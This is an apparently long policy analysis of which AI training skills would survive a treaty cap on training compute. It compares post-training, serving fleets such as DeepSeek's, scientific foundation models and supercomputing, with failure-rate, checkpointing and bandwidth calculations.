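A treaty could cap pretraining but leave post-training free, and some people would expect frontier skills to survive almost intact. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, supports this view with its claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of gains. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* also describes a shift away from pretraining, which OpenAI had scaled up a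 millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Without a limit on post-training, engineers could work on full-size models with tens of thousands of chips for as long as they liked. Caputo expected that more companies would reach the frontier if pretraining stopped being the main route to it, and more would then have these skills.

The same history also offers some support for the opposite view, that post-training lets important pretraining skills lapse. SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI had problems with pretraining during this period and has since fixed them. This is the nearest thing to a natural experiment, because OpenAI was a leading laboratory intensely busy with post-training and still struggled to pretrain a successor. But it trained GPT-4.5 in those years, so it had not stopped pretraining, and the trouble may have come from the difficulty of training larger models rather than from lost skill.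 If lost skill was part of the problem, the recovery suggests that a well-staffed laboratory can regain it.

Cursor's later choices also suggest that post-training is not a complete substitute for pretraining. Rush reports that a lower loss in continued pretraining led to better results from reinforcement learning afterwards, so a team with weak pretraining skills would do worse in both stages. According to Pulse 2.0's trade report *Cursor*, by the time of Composer 2.5 the company was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Cursor had done well with other people's base models but evidently saw a reason to make its own, and it did so with a partner that owned a very large cluster.

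Unlimited post-training would probably preserve most of the software skills and much of the judgment that long runs require. It would do less to maintain skills in collecting web-scale data, designing new architectures and running one enormous synchronous job. Limiting post-training to 10²³ FLOP would give engineers even less practice at running large clusters, but they would still have to split a full-size model across chips and update it.

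How much these gaps matter depends on what a party would do after breaking out. Pretraining a larger model from scratch would require the skills that post-training exercises least. But if the party instead applied a hundred times the permitted amount of reinforcement learning to a model it already had, its engineers would be doing work they had practised all along, on the same model and with mostly the same software.

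## Running very large models for users

Serving models to users is the legal work most likely to keep thousands of chips busy all year under a cap. Post-training on a large cluster reaches the draft treaty's limit within days, but the treaty sets no FLOP limit on answering users' requests. A company with a popular model would still run a very large fleet, and its engineers would replace broken parts, tune software and watch for faults. How well this prepares them for a frontier training run depends on how the fleet is organised.

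### From prompt to answer

DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At one byte each, the parameters fill 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the memory of a server with eight H100s. An operator using such servers therefore has to split each copy of the model across more than one.

Most of the parameters belong to experts. V3 has 256 experts in each of 58 layers, and a router in each of these layers picks eight for each token. The operator puts different experts on different chips. When a token reaches one of these layers, its chip sends the token's current values to the chips that hold the chosen experts, and they send back their results.

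Chips can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, so their arithmetic speed limits how fast they do it. They have to generate the answer one token at a time, and for each token they fetch many parameters from memory but do very little arithmetic with them. Operators therefore generate answers for many users together, so they can use each fetch for many tokens.

The chips also store intermediate results for every token so far, because the model uses them to generate later tokens. Without this store, called the key-value cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole conversation before generating each new token. The cache takes up memory, which limits how many users a chip can serve at once. Operators can also save it to disk and reload it when a user continues a conversation.

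Many operators use separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing answers. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) explains that writing benefits from larger groups because each chip has fewer experts to fetch and more memory left for the cache. Reading often works better in smaller groups, since spreading the experts thinly tends to overload some chips while others wait. The gain from separating the two can be modest. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on a large open model from Nvidia, reports up to about 10 percent more throughput. *Prorsa* (2026) shows that the same split can speed up generating answers for reinforcement learning.

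A serving fleet contains synchronous jobs, but they are small. Within a group, the exchange between experts is synchronous, so one late chip delays all the others. The Nemotron team sends each new request to the least busy worker and makes extra copies of the experts that many tokens need.

### DeepSeek's fleet

DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of its serving system in early 2025. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces it, and Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) summarises it. The company ran V3 and R1 on servers with eight H800s each. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. Four servers formed a unit for reading prompts, and 18 formed a unit for writing responses. Each of the 144 chips in a writing unit held two experts per layer. This made 288 places for 256 experts,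 and the 32 spare places held copies of the busiest ones.

In 24 hours the fleet received 608 billion tokens of input, found 342 billion of them in the cache, and wrote 168 billion tokens. A reading server handled 73,700 tokens a second, including cached ones, and a writing server produced 14,800. From these figures one can work out how many servers did each job on average:

Reading: 608 × 10⁹ / (86,400 × 73,700) ≈ 95.5 servers

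Writing: 168 × 10⁹ / (86,400 × 14,800) ≈ 131.4 servers

The sum is 226.9, almost exactly the average of 226.75 that DeepSeek reported, so the fleet had about 24 reading units and seven writing units.

DeepSeek's serving fleet had about 1,800 chips, nearly as many as the 2,048 H800s used to train V3, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. But all 2,048 chips had to stay synchronized during training, while the largest group that had to do so in the serving fleet had 144. DeepSeek could serve more users by adding more units of the same size.

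According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka modellerini daha ucuza çalıştıran altyapı açık kaynak oldu*, a Turkish news report, DeepSeek now processes 155 trillion tokens a day, about 200 times as many as in the 2025 account. Computation has grown much less because the cache now covers about 96 percent of what customers send.

Other large operators rarely publish both how many machines they use and how fast those machines run, so the best comparisons come from open-source projects, benchmarks and small users. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system of 12 servers, and vLLM, another open-source project, reports the speed it reached on newer chips. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* lists benchmark results for R1, which has the same architecture as V3. Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim*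 covers a call-center consultancy that rented one server in 2026 to run a newer DeepSeek model.

| Source | Chips | Tokens written per second, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, writing units | 144 H800s per unit | 1,850 |
| LMSYS | 96 H100s, for reading and writing | 2,790 |
| vLLM | H200s | 2,200 |
| NVIDIA, benchmark | 288 GB300s | 8,660 |
| NVIDIA, benchmark | 8 B300s | 8,790 |
| Tom's Hardware, one server | 4 H200s | 53 |

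The workloads differ too much for a ranking. The consultancy's coding agents made the model read about 1,000 old tokens for each new one, so its server spent most of its time reading. Nvidia's two results are easier to compare. The larger system had 36 times as many chips and generated about 35 times as many tokens, so output per chip was almost the same at both scales.

The open-source teams matched DeepSeek's speed per chip, and DeepSeek has now released its own serving software. A team that had forgotten how to serve a large model could download much of what it needed. The consultancy still took five attempts to get its model running stably.

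### When a chip fails during training

If one chip fails on average every M hours, and failures are independent, a synchronous job on n chips stops about every M/n hours.

Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s in 2024. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 78 percent of them to hardware. The average time between interruptions was:

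54 × 24 / 419 ≈ 3.1 hours

If every interruption is counted as a chip failure, multiplying by 16,384 gives an M of about 51,000 hours, or nearly six years, per chip. The same M gives very different results for jobs of other sizes.

| Chips in the job | Average time between interruptions |
|---|---|
| 384 | 5.5 days |
| 2,048 | 25 hours |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes |

At this rate, a team that trained on 384 chips for a month, as the SmolLM3 team did, would have five or six interruptions. Meta's team had almost eight a day. According to *MCCL* (2026), a cluster of 100,000 chips loses its first network link within half an hour if each link fails once in five years.

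To avoid starting again from the beginning, engineers regularly save a checkpoint. *MoFa* (2025) lists what it has to contain: the parameters, the optimizer's records and the state of the random number generators. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Suppose each save stops the job for a time d, failures come every T on average, and the team saves at intervals of t. Saving takes up a share d/t of the time. A failure destroys on average half an interval of work, which costs a further share t/2T. The total is smallest when the two costs are equal:

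t = √(2dT)

For the Llama 3 run, the average time between failures, T, was about 186 minutes. If a save took one minute, the best interval between saves would be √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes, and saving and repeated work would take up about 10 percent of the run. If engineers cut the save to ten seconds, the best interval would be about 8 minutes, and saving and repeated work would take up about 4 percent. Restarts of ten minutes each would add another 5 percent.

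Meta spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training. With an earlier model, OPT-175B, dealing with failures took up 56 percent of the training time, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95 to 97 percent useful training time for a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips. Part of this improvement came from better software and hardware, which would still be there after a pause. But Meta learned what to fix by repeatedly running large jobs.

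The later job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. With eight chips in a server, M comes to about 83,000 hours, roughly 60 percent higher than in the Llama 3 run. At that rate, a job on 100,000 chips would stop every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues give a figure of 18 minutes, so either failures increase faster than the number of chips, or the two figures measure different things. A fully synchronous restart at that size took up to 10 minutes, which left only 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44 percent. An engineer who had only worked with a few thousand chips might not expect to lose so much time based on the simple formula.

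### The same failure in a serving fleet

At Llama 3's failure rate, DeepSeek's fleet of 1,800 chips would have a failure about every 28 hours, and its training cluster would have had one about every 25 hours. A failure in the cluster would have stopped the whole training job, while a failure in one of the fleet's writing units would stop at most 18 of the 131 writing servers.

When a server breaks, the load balancer sends new requests to the units that still work. Users with half-written answers have to wait while another unit reprocesses their conversations, unless the cache is also on disk. Engineers can replace the broken server with a spare and load the parameters from a file that never changes. They lose some computing time but no training progress, and they don't have to choose a checkpoint.

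Failures are still expensive in units this large. *ExpertPlex* (2026) describes a DeepSeek-V3 arrangement in which 32 chips read prompts, 320 write responses, and each group must hold a complete copy of the model. Engineers who keep 320 chips in sync are practising a training engineer's job on a small scale.

Training is also becoming more like serving. Salpekar and colleagues divide a job into replicas of several thousand chips, each of which trains on part of the data. When a chip fails, only its replica stops, and the others continue without it until it catches up. In their test with 98,000 chips, this raised the share of time spent on useful work from 44 to 80 percent. If large runs start to work this way, experience with moving work away from failed serving units would help a returning team more than it does today. But the replicas still have to combine their gradients after every step,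 and each replica is far larger than a serving unit.

### What carries over to a large run

Experience maintaining equipment carries over best from serving to training. About three quarters of the interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues list for the 32,000-chip job came from parts or maintenance that a serving fleet also has to deal with. Faulty memory on the chips caused 22.9 percent of the interruptions, and devices on the connections inside each server caused 18 percent. Serving engineers would keep replacing these parts, along with cables and disks, on far more machines than a small training team has. Power and cooling need similar attention in both settings, but a synchronous training job can make a whole cluster's demand rise and fall together, while user requests reach a serving fleet at different times.

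Kernel work carries over to training as well. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tracked how fast various chips served DeepSeek's new model after its release. On AMD's chips, the speed rose more than a hundredfold in 26 days. The jump partly reflects how badly the first version ran, but it also shows how much low-level work a new model creates for serving engineers. DeepSeek served V3 in the same number formats it had used for training, so its engineers dealt with the same rounding problems in both. But serving has no backward pass, so it would give them no practice with those routines.

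The draft treaty would slowly reduce this kernel work. Companies would have no new frontier models to adapt their software to, and the draft restricts research into more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues also say the research ban would need to cover better inference algorithms. After a few years of running the same models on the same chips, engineers might have little left to optimise.

Engineers might also practise on the wrong hardware. DeepSeek now serves one of its models on Huawei chips, which generate text about 42 percent as fast as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *陸算力助攻AI獲利爆發 德銀估推理API毛利率高達80%*. The report quotes a Deutsche Bank analyst who says large-scale pretraining in China still depends on foreign chips. Engineers who spent a pause writing kernels for one company's chips would have to adapt if a breakout used another's.

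Serving a model gives no practice at combining gradients across a cluster. Even connecting the chips at the start of a training job is difficult at scale. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which this took 1,000 seconds with 2,048 chips. Meta's version of the software that connects the chips takes 17 seconds for 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds for 98,000. A team returning to training could reuse that software, but might struggle to repair it on a new cluster.

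Serving also uses no optimizer, whose stored values make up most of a training checkpoint, and produces no loss curve, so some of the worst training faults never appear. For example, when a chip occasionally miscalculates during training without raising an error, the mistake enters the model's parameters and the gradient exchange spreads it to every replica. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini. During serving, the same fault can give a user a bad answer, but it cannot damage the parameters.

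Numerical faults of this kind caused only 5.5 percent of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-chip job, but they were among the hardest to diagnose. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 cases to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters suddenly jumped to enormous values. The engineers worked out which server held those parameters and tested it. Automatic tools handled many of the routine failures, so counting interruptions overstates how well serving prepares engineers for training.

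### How slow cables would shrink the overlap

Article VII of the draft treaty would let inspectors slow the connections between chips, and it would also allow limits on the chips' speed, memory bandwidth and number formats. Scher and colleagues expect slower connections alone to stop training while still allowing models to be run for users.

The draft gives no bandwidth figure for monitored data centers, but elsewhere it treats machines as one cluster if more than 25 gigabits a second can pass between them. Suppose inspectors limited each server to that speed. At two bytes each, the gradients of a model the size of V3 take up about 1.3 terabytes, or 84 gigabytes per server if each copy of the model is spread over 16 servers. To combine its gradients with those of the other copies, each server has to send roughly twice that amount. This would take 54 seconds under the limit, compared with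 less than half a second at the 400 gigabits a second per chip that is common in training clusters. A complete training step in Meta's largest jobs takes about 20 seconds, so the limit would make training several times slower, even without counting the traffic inside each copy.

DeepSeek's way of serving would not work under this limit either. V3 represents a token as a list of 7,168 numbers. In each of 58 layers, a writing unit sends this list to eight experts at one byte per number and gets the results back at two bytes per number, so each token causes about 10 megabytes of traffic. At DeepSeek's speed, this is about 150 gigabits a second for each chip, or 1,200 for a server, and most of it goes to other servers. Slow cables therefore allow inference only if a whole copy of the model fits inside one server or a tightly connected rack.

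With newer chips, one server is enough to serve a very large model. A server with eight B300s has more than 2 terabytes of memory, enough to hold three copies of DeepSeek-V3. In Nvidia's benchmark, eight B300s served DeepSeek-R1 as fast per chip as the 288-chip system did. Inspectors could therefore slow the links between such servers with little effect on users, though a company with only older chips might have to replace them or serve smaller models.

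With only slow cables between servers, engineers would look after thousands of servers that work independently. They would still replace chips and write kernels, but they would no longer maintain a fast network or synchronize large groups of servers. DeepSeek used to move servers from its fleet to research and training at night, when it had fewer users, and slow cables would end that practice. Slow cables would also prevent full post-training of the largest models in the same data center, because the parameters and optimizer state must be spread across about 200 chips or more. A treaty could exempt some clusters for approved training, but only the engineers there would keep practising with fast links.

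The networking limit would become less effective if engineers learned to train with less communication, for example by combining gradients less often, so the draft restricts research into distributed training. Another option is to leave networking unrestricted and have inspectors check the work itself, by asking operators to declare each job and rerunning a sample. That would preserve more of the overlap between serving and training skills.

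The ratings below are inferences, as before. They assume a laboratory that serves a frontier-scale model on thousands of chips. They apply to the staff who run that service, which a pretraining specialist at the same company might never work on.

| Skill | With a fast network | With slow links between servers | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Not at all | Not at all | Serving needs no training dataset |
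| Architecture and hyperparameter choice | Not at all | Not at all | The model is finished, and nobody changes its design |
| Distributed training software | Partly | Slightly | Large units split a model and exchange results, but never compute gradients |
| Kernels and number formats | Fully | Fully | Serving depends on fast low-precision routines, though not on those for the backward pass |
| Cluster operation | Fully | Partly | The same parts fail and need replacing, but slow links leave no fast network to maintain |
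| Managing a long run | Not at all | Not at all | A fleet has no loss curve and no training progress to lose |
| Evaluation | Partly | Partly | Engineers check that faster software has not made answers worse, but never judge a half-trained model |
| Coordinating a large team | Partly | Partly | A large service needs several teams on call, but nobody has to plan and steer a single run |

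## Scientific foundation models

A scientific foundation model is a large model that learns from records of nature, such as genomes, proteins, past weather or the structure of materials, and that scientists use for many tasks. Engineers who train one work with training data, gradients and loss curves, which engineers who serve a finished model never handle. Governments would probably want this work to continue under a cap, because it may lead to new medicines and better forecasts. Training these models could therefore become the main kind of very large pretraining that stayed legal.

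### Learning from DNA, proteins and weather

The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, released Evo 2 with Nvidia in 2025. The model learns much like a language model, by reading DNA one letter at a time and predicting the next letter. The team adapted its training software from GPT-NeoX, a library for training language models. An early version of the architecture, StripedHyena, also first appeared as a language model. An engineer who moved from chatbots to Evo 2 would recognise most of the work, including the scaling ladder of progressively larger training runs and the checkpoints.

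Some of the work would be new to her. Evo 2 can take in a million letters of DNA at once, because the DNA that controls a gene may lie far from it. Engineers therefore have to split a single sequence across several chips. The architecture also replaces much of the usual attention mechanism with convolutions, which handle long sequences with less compute but need their own low-level routines.

Protein models often learn by predicting hidden parts of a protein from the rest. ESM3, from the start-up EvolutionaryScale, does this with tokens that describe a protein's shape and function as well as its chemical sequence. Materials models can learn from physics calculations. Meta's UMA was trained on about half a billion atomic structures, with energies and forces that other programs had already computed.

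Weather models are further from language models. Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes two snapshots of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. It has only about 37 million parameters but applies them again and again at points all over the globe, so the formula C = 6ND does not work for it. Its compute has to come from the hardware instead. DeepMind used 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips, each with a peak speed of 275 trillion operations per second, for about four weeks. At an assumed utilization of 40 percent, that gives:

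32 × (2.75 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (2.42 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

The data work differs too. Genomes are available in public databases, so engineers don't have to scrape the web for them, but they still remove duplicates and decide how much of each kind of organism to include. The Evo 2 team left out viruses that infect animals and plants as a safety precaution. Weather teams have no such choice of sources, because they can only learn from the history of one atmosphere.

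### Which models fit under the cap

The next table compares four models. The parameter and token counts are the developers' figures, except for ESM3's token count, which is calculated from its reported FLOP. The last column converts the FLOP into days on one H100 at 40 percent utilization.

| Model | Subject | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | H100 chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 (2025) | DNA | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 65,000 |
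| ESM3 (2024) | Proteins | 98 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 31,000 |
| xTrimoPGLM (2023) | Proteins | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 18,000 |
| GraphCast (2023) | Weather | 37 million | Does not apply | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 250 |

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, only GraphCast could be trained without approval, and it is close to the 10²² FLOP threshold. If its hardware utilization was above 47 percent, it exceeded that threshold. The Chinese company BioMap could train xTrimoPGLM again with approval. ESM3's training compute was 7 percent over the ban threshold, so EvolutionaryScale could have stayed under it by training on slightly less data.

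Evo 2 is the only one of the four that would clearly need an exception. Its developers used more than 2,000 H100s and about two-thirds of the compute DeepSeek used for V3. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter version on 2.4 trillion tokens, which took about 10²³ FLOP and would fit easily under the cap. Later scientific models may well be larger than Evo 2.

Even a permitted run can give engineers a lot of practice. BioMap trained xTrimoPGLM for about five months on 768 A100s, the Nvidia chips that preceded the H100. That implies a utilization of only about 18 percent, so a more efficient team would have finished sooner. Five months is still longer than many frontier runs, and a cap on FLOP would allow the whole run.

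### The exceptions on offer

Article VIII of the draft treaty restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. It permits and encourages work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, provided the work does not advance "general cognitive capabilities". One paragraph adds "toward ASI levels" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), but another omits this phrase. A protein model that also made chatbots slightly better at reasoning might therefore be allowed under the first of these paragraphs but not the second.

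The article's exemption covers the research restrictions but not the FLOP limits in Article IV. Repeating the Evo 2 training run would therefore be forbidden, even though the research itself is permitted, unless the team qualified for one of the treaty's carve-outs. A drug-discovery team could claim to be working on medical technology, which the carve-out clause lists, while a climate team would have to persuade the head of the technical body that its work was safe.

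The list of approved techniques could also restrict this work. Biologists could study a new architecture for DNA, but could not use it above 10²² FLOP until the technical body added it to the list. If the architecture also processed ordinary text with much less compute, the treaty's research division might treat it as an advance in training general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues would let that division either prohibit restricted research or allow it under monitoring. StripedHyena suggests that such cases would arise, since the same architecture has been used for both text and DNA.

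Even small scientific models would need an exception under a different proposal. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years, according to a Nautilus interview with two of them. Factories would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Krueger (2026) explains in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that nobody could use the new chips to advance frontier AI, even after stealing them. But a meteorologist could not use them to train a weather model either. In the forum post *we need a hardware moratorium now*, a supporter of a similar halt concedes that it would disrupt scientific computing, weather modelling and medical imaging.

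An opinion article in Mint by three of the hardwired-pause report's authors offers a way around this. It says that with "adequate cooperation", states could set up internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could still use training-capable chips. The research there would have to be declared and transparent. The article sets no limit on a preserve's size and does not say who could work there, which sciences would qualify or whether staff could later return to a national laboratory.

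Those details would largely determine how a preserve affected training skills. Suppose it had several thousand chips and took visiting engineers from many countries. By the end of a ten-year pause, most of the original engineers would probably have left ordinary laboratories, and many of the people with recent experience of large runs might be former staff of the preserve. If transparency meant publishing code and training logs, engineers elsewhere could learn from them too.

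A preserve would also put skilled staff and training-capable chips in the same place, where the host country could seize the chips and try to recruit the people. But a few large sites are easier to guard than many small ones. Scher and colleagues make this argument for gathering chips into facilities that other countries could monitor and, if necessary, disable.

### Models that mix science with general text

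Inspectors could recognise a pure DNA model fairly easily. Its training data consists almost entirely of four letters, and the model cannot answer a question in English. A team could cheat by writing each byte of text as four DNA letters, and a dataset the size of Evo 2's would then hold about 580 billion tokens of text. But disguised English has very different statistics from real genomes, so an inspector with access to the data should notice.

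The boundary is much less clear when scientists start from a language model. Google and Yale University further trained Gemma, one of Google's open language models, on lists of the genes active in individual cells, written as text. The resulting model, C2S-Scale, has up to 27 billion parameters. Training the largest version on a billion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below any limit in the draft, so a treaty would hardly affect projects like this.

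Intern-S1, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a harder case. Its developers started from an open language model in 2025 and continued pretraining on 5 trillion tokens, about half of them scientific. The model uses 28 billion parameters for each token:

6 × (28 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

The draft would count this as post-training of an older model, and it is more than eight times the limit. The laboratory might apply for a scientific carve-out. However, the non-scientific half of the data is about 2.5 trillion tokens, while the usual rule of thumb gives 1.8 trillion for an entire language model trained at the 10²⁴ FLOP cap. A carve-out that required only half the data to be scientific could therefore allow a complete general-purpose training run.

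Requiring a higher share would not fully solve the problem, because scientific papers and textbooks also teach a model English, mathematics and reasoning. Intern-S1's developers call it a "specialized generalist". Its 2026 successor, Intern-S1-Pro, has about a trillion total parameters, as many as Kimi K2, so the engineers who train it work with a frontier-size model.

Inspectors could test the partly trained model as well as its data, and stop a scientific run if scores on general tests rose too far. This would limit what the model could do but not what the engineers learned, since a run that produced a harmless protein model would give them the same practice at recovering from a crash.

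### How ready a scientific team would be

A laboratory with a generous carve-out could keep a whole pretraining team at work. If it trained one model like Evo 2 a year on 2,000 chips, each run would last at least a month. At the failure rate Meta recorded with Llama 3, the team would face about one interruption a day. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $3 million, enough for a wrong decision to matter. Tatel's finding on occasional practice suggests that even one run a year could help, though that finding is about physical skills.

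The run would still be small by the standards of 2026. Nautilus quotes William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who co-wrote the hardwired-pause paper, as saying that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. That is about 50 times as many chips as Evo 2 used, and at Meta's failure rate, a synchronous job on that many would stop every half hour. Evo 2 is also much easier to fit into memory, since its training state would fill eight H100s, while a trillion-parameter model's would fill 200.

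Scientific teams are also smaller. About 50 people signed the Evo 2 paper and about 25 signed the ESM3 paper, and many of them were biologists or did laboratory work. Scher and colleagues count 199 authors for DeepSeek-V3, 470 contributors to GPT-5 and 1,135 to Gemini 1.5. Author lists are a poor measure of who ran the training, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a scientific project gives less practice at coordinating specialists.

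Of the skills used to build scientific models, evaluation has the least in common with frontier language model work. EvolutionaryScale tested ESM3 by using it to design a new fluorescent protein, which scientists then made in a laboratory to see whether it glowed. Forecasters can compare GraphCast's predictions with the weather that followed. Engineers do not learn from either kind of test how to tell whether a language model's higher programming score comes from better programming or from a fault in the scoring program.

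The ratings below are inferences, as they are for the other activities. The first column assumes regular runs below the cap on a few hundred chips, and the second assumes a yearly run like Evo 2, allowed under an exception to the cap.

| Skill | Below the cap | With an exception | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Partly | Partly | Datasets can run to trillions of tokens, but contain little or no web text |
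| Architecture and hyperparameter choice | Fully | Fully | Teams use scaling ladders and try new designs, as far as the approved list allows |
| Distributed training software | Partly | Fully | A large run combines gradients across thousands of chips and may split single sequences between them |
| Kernels and number formats | Partly | Fully | Evo 2 needed special routines for its convolutions and used 8-bit arithmetic for part of the model |
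| Cluster operation | Slightly | Partly | Two thousand chips fail about once a day, far less often than a frontier cluster |
| Managing a long run | Partly | Fully | The team watches a costly job for weeks and decides when to go back or change a setting |
| Evaluation | Slightly | Slightly | Most tests concern biology, chemistry or weather |
| Coordinating a large team | Slightly | Partly | Projects involve dozens of people, not hundreds |

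These skills would help in a breakout only if the people who had them could move to a language-model team. No count of such moves seems to exist, but a few cases are well known. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, worked on Evo 2 during a sabbatical in 2024 and returned to OpenAI that November. Liam Fedus, who had led post-training at OpenAI, left in 2025 to co-found Periodic Labs, which applies AI to materials science. These cases show that experienced people can move into scientific work quickly, but they are little evidence of how well someone who had trained only protein models for years could train a frontier language model.

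Companies could also make such moves internally. Google DeepMind develops both GraphCast and the Gemini language models, and Nvidia helped to train Evo 2 while building its own Nemotron language models. Under a cap, either could assign language-model engineers to biology and call them back later. Public policy might encourage this: the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that if automated AI research becomes too dangerous, incentives should steer compute and talent elsewhere, including into new applications. The draft treaty would let American and Chinese auditors work inside former AI research organisations, where they could look for forbidden projects but would have no reason to object to an engineer getting better at running a permitted one.

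The benefits of scientific models are a strong reason to accept some of this risk, but many of those benefits do not require very large runs. GraphCast beat the leading conventional weather forecasting system on most measures after training on 32 chips. AlphaFold 2, whose predictions of protein structure earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, has only about 93 million parameters. The case for more compute is stronger for genome models, because they learn from trillions of DNA letters, and Evo 2 has shown promise at distinguishing harmful from harmless mutations in a breast-cancer gene. A treaty could therefore preserve much of the known benefit by making approval easy for runs below the cap. Allowing scientific runs above the cap would add less certain benefits and would provide most of the additional practice engineers get with large clusters and long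 runs.

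## Scientific supercomputing

Scientists also run very large computations that involve no AI. A supercomputing centre may simulate the climate, an exploding star or the air around a wing on thousands of the same chips that train language models. A compute cap would not restrict this work, so the engineers who keep the machines running would stay in practice whatever happened to the AI laboratories. Teams have also trained language models on several of these machines since 2023, which gives some direct evidence of how far the skills transfer.

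### The machines and their staff

An exascale machine can do at least 10¹⁸ operations a second in 64-bit arithmetic. Simulations often need this precision because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Language models train well with 16 bits or fewer, and chips do that arithmetic much faster. Alps, the main machine of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), has reached 4.3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in 64-bit arithmetic, less than half the exascale threshold. Its 16-bit peak is about 25 times higher.

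The next table gives the sizes of three public machines in accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. The number for Alps comes from *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026), written by the centre's engineers and their partners. *AERIS* (2025), a paper on a weather model, describes Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and LUMI, in Finland. The last column compares peak speeds in 16-bit arithmetic, on the assumption that an Alps chip matches an H100 and each LUMI server has four accelerators.

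| Machine | Accelerators | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 63,744 | 30,000 |
| Alps | 10,752 | 11,000 |
| LUMI | About 11,900 | 4,600 |

OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra, so the largest AI clusters are at least three times as powerful as Aurora. But at 30 percent utilization, Aurora could reach the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 32 hours.

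The staff of such a centre divide the machine's time among competing researchers. They also tune the network, track down faulty parts and help users adapt their programs. At CSCS, simulations, weather forecasting and AI share one machine, and engineers can move servers from one use to another by changing software labels. The centre's largest AI project competed for time with work on the Gordon Bell Prize, a supercomputing award. A storm also once interrupted the lake-water cooling.

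### Simulations and training runs

A typical physics simulation divides space into cells and gives each chip a block of them. In every time step, each chip updates its own cells and exchanges values with the chips that hold the neighbouring blocks. All the chips advance together, as in a large pretraining run, so engineers have to plan for failures and save checkpoints in the same way. The square-root formula that CSCS and its partners used to set checkpoint intervals for a language model comes from long scientific computations.

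Chips communicate differently in simulations than in training. If a chip in a simulation holds a cube of 500 × 500 × 500 cells, or 125 million, only the outer layer of about 1.5 million cells touches another chip's block. The chip therefore sends little more than 1 percent of its data at each step, mostly to a few neighbours. In training, the copies of the model have to exchange gradients for every parameter, so a network that works well for simulations may be poorly suited to training.

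Simulations can also become unstable. If the time step is too long, the values may grow without limit, much as the loss diverges when the learning rate is too high. But engineers can often calculate a safe time step from the equations and the cell size, while they have to find a safe learning rate by experiment. Scientists can also check a simulation against known laws, such as the conservation of energy, but a language model's loss can keep falling while a fault goes unnoticed, as happened with SmolLM3. Staff who only run simulations get no practice at judging whether a model is learning properly.

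### Ten steps of a trillion-parameter model

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is an exascale supercomputer with AMD chips. Most training software in 2023 was written for Nvidia chips, so a team led from Oak Ridge had to adapt it. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team translated Nvidia's code, built some routines in advance because the usual automatic method failed, and worked with AMD on missing software.

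They then had to decide how to split a model across the chips. The links between Frontier's servers are at least four times slower than those inside a server, so the team kept the most frequent exchanges, which happen after every layer, within one server. For the other settings, an automatic search did some of the work that an experienced engineer would have done by judgment. It tried many combinations on a model with 175 billion parameters, with a limit of 20 minutes per trial. Many trials ran out of memory, but this became less common as the search went on.

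The team reached 38 percent of peak speed with a 22-billion-parameter model, 36 percent with 175 billion and 32 percent with a trillion. These results are near or above the top of the range that Epoch AI assumes for pretraining. However, the team trained the trillion-parameter model for only ten steps. It trained none of the models to completion and had not intended to. The work shows that supercomputing specialists can run thousands of chips efficiently, but not that they can keep a model learning for months.

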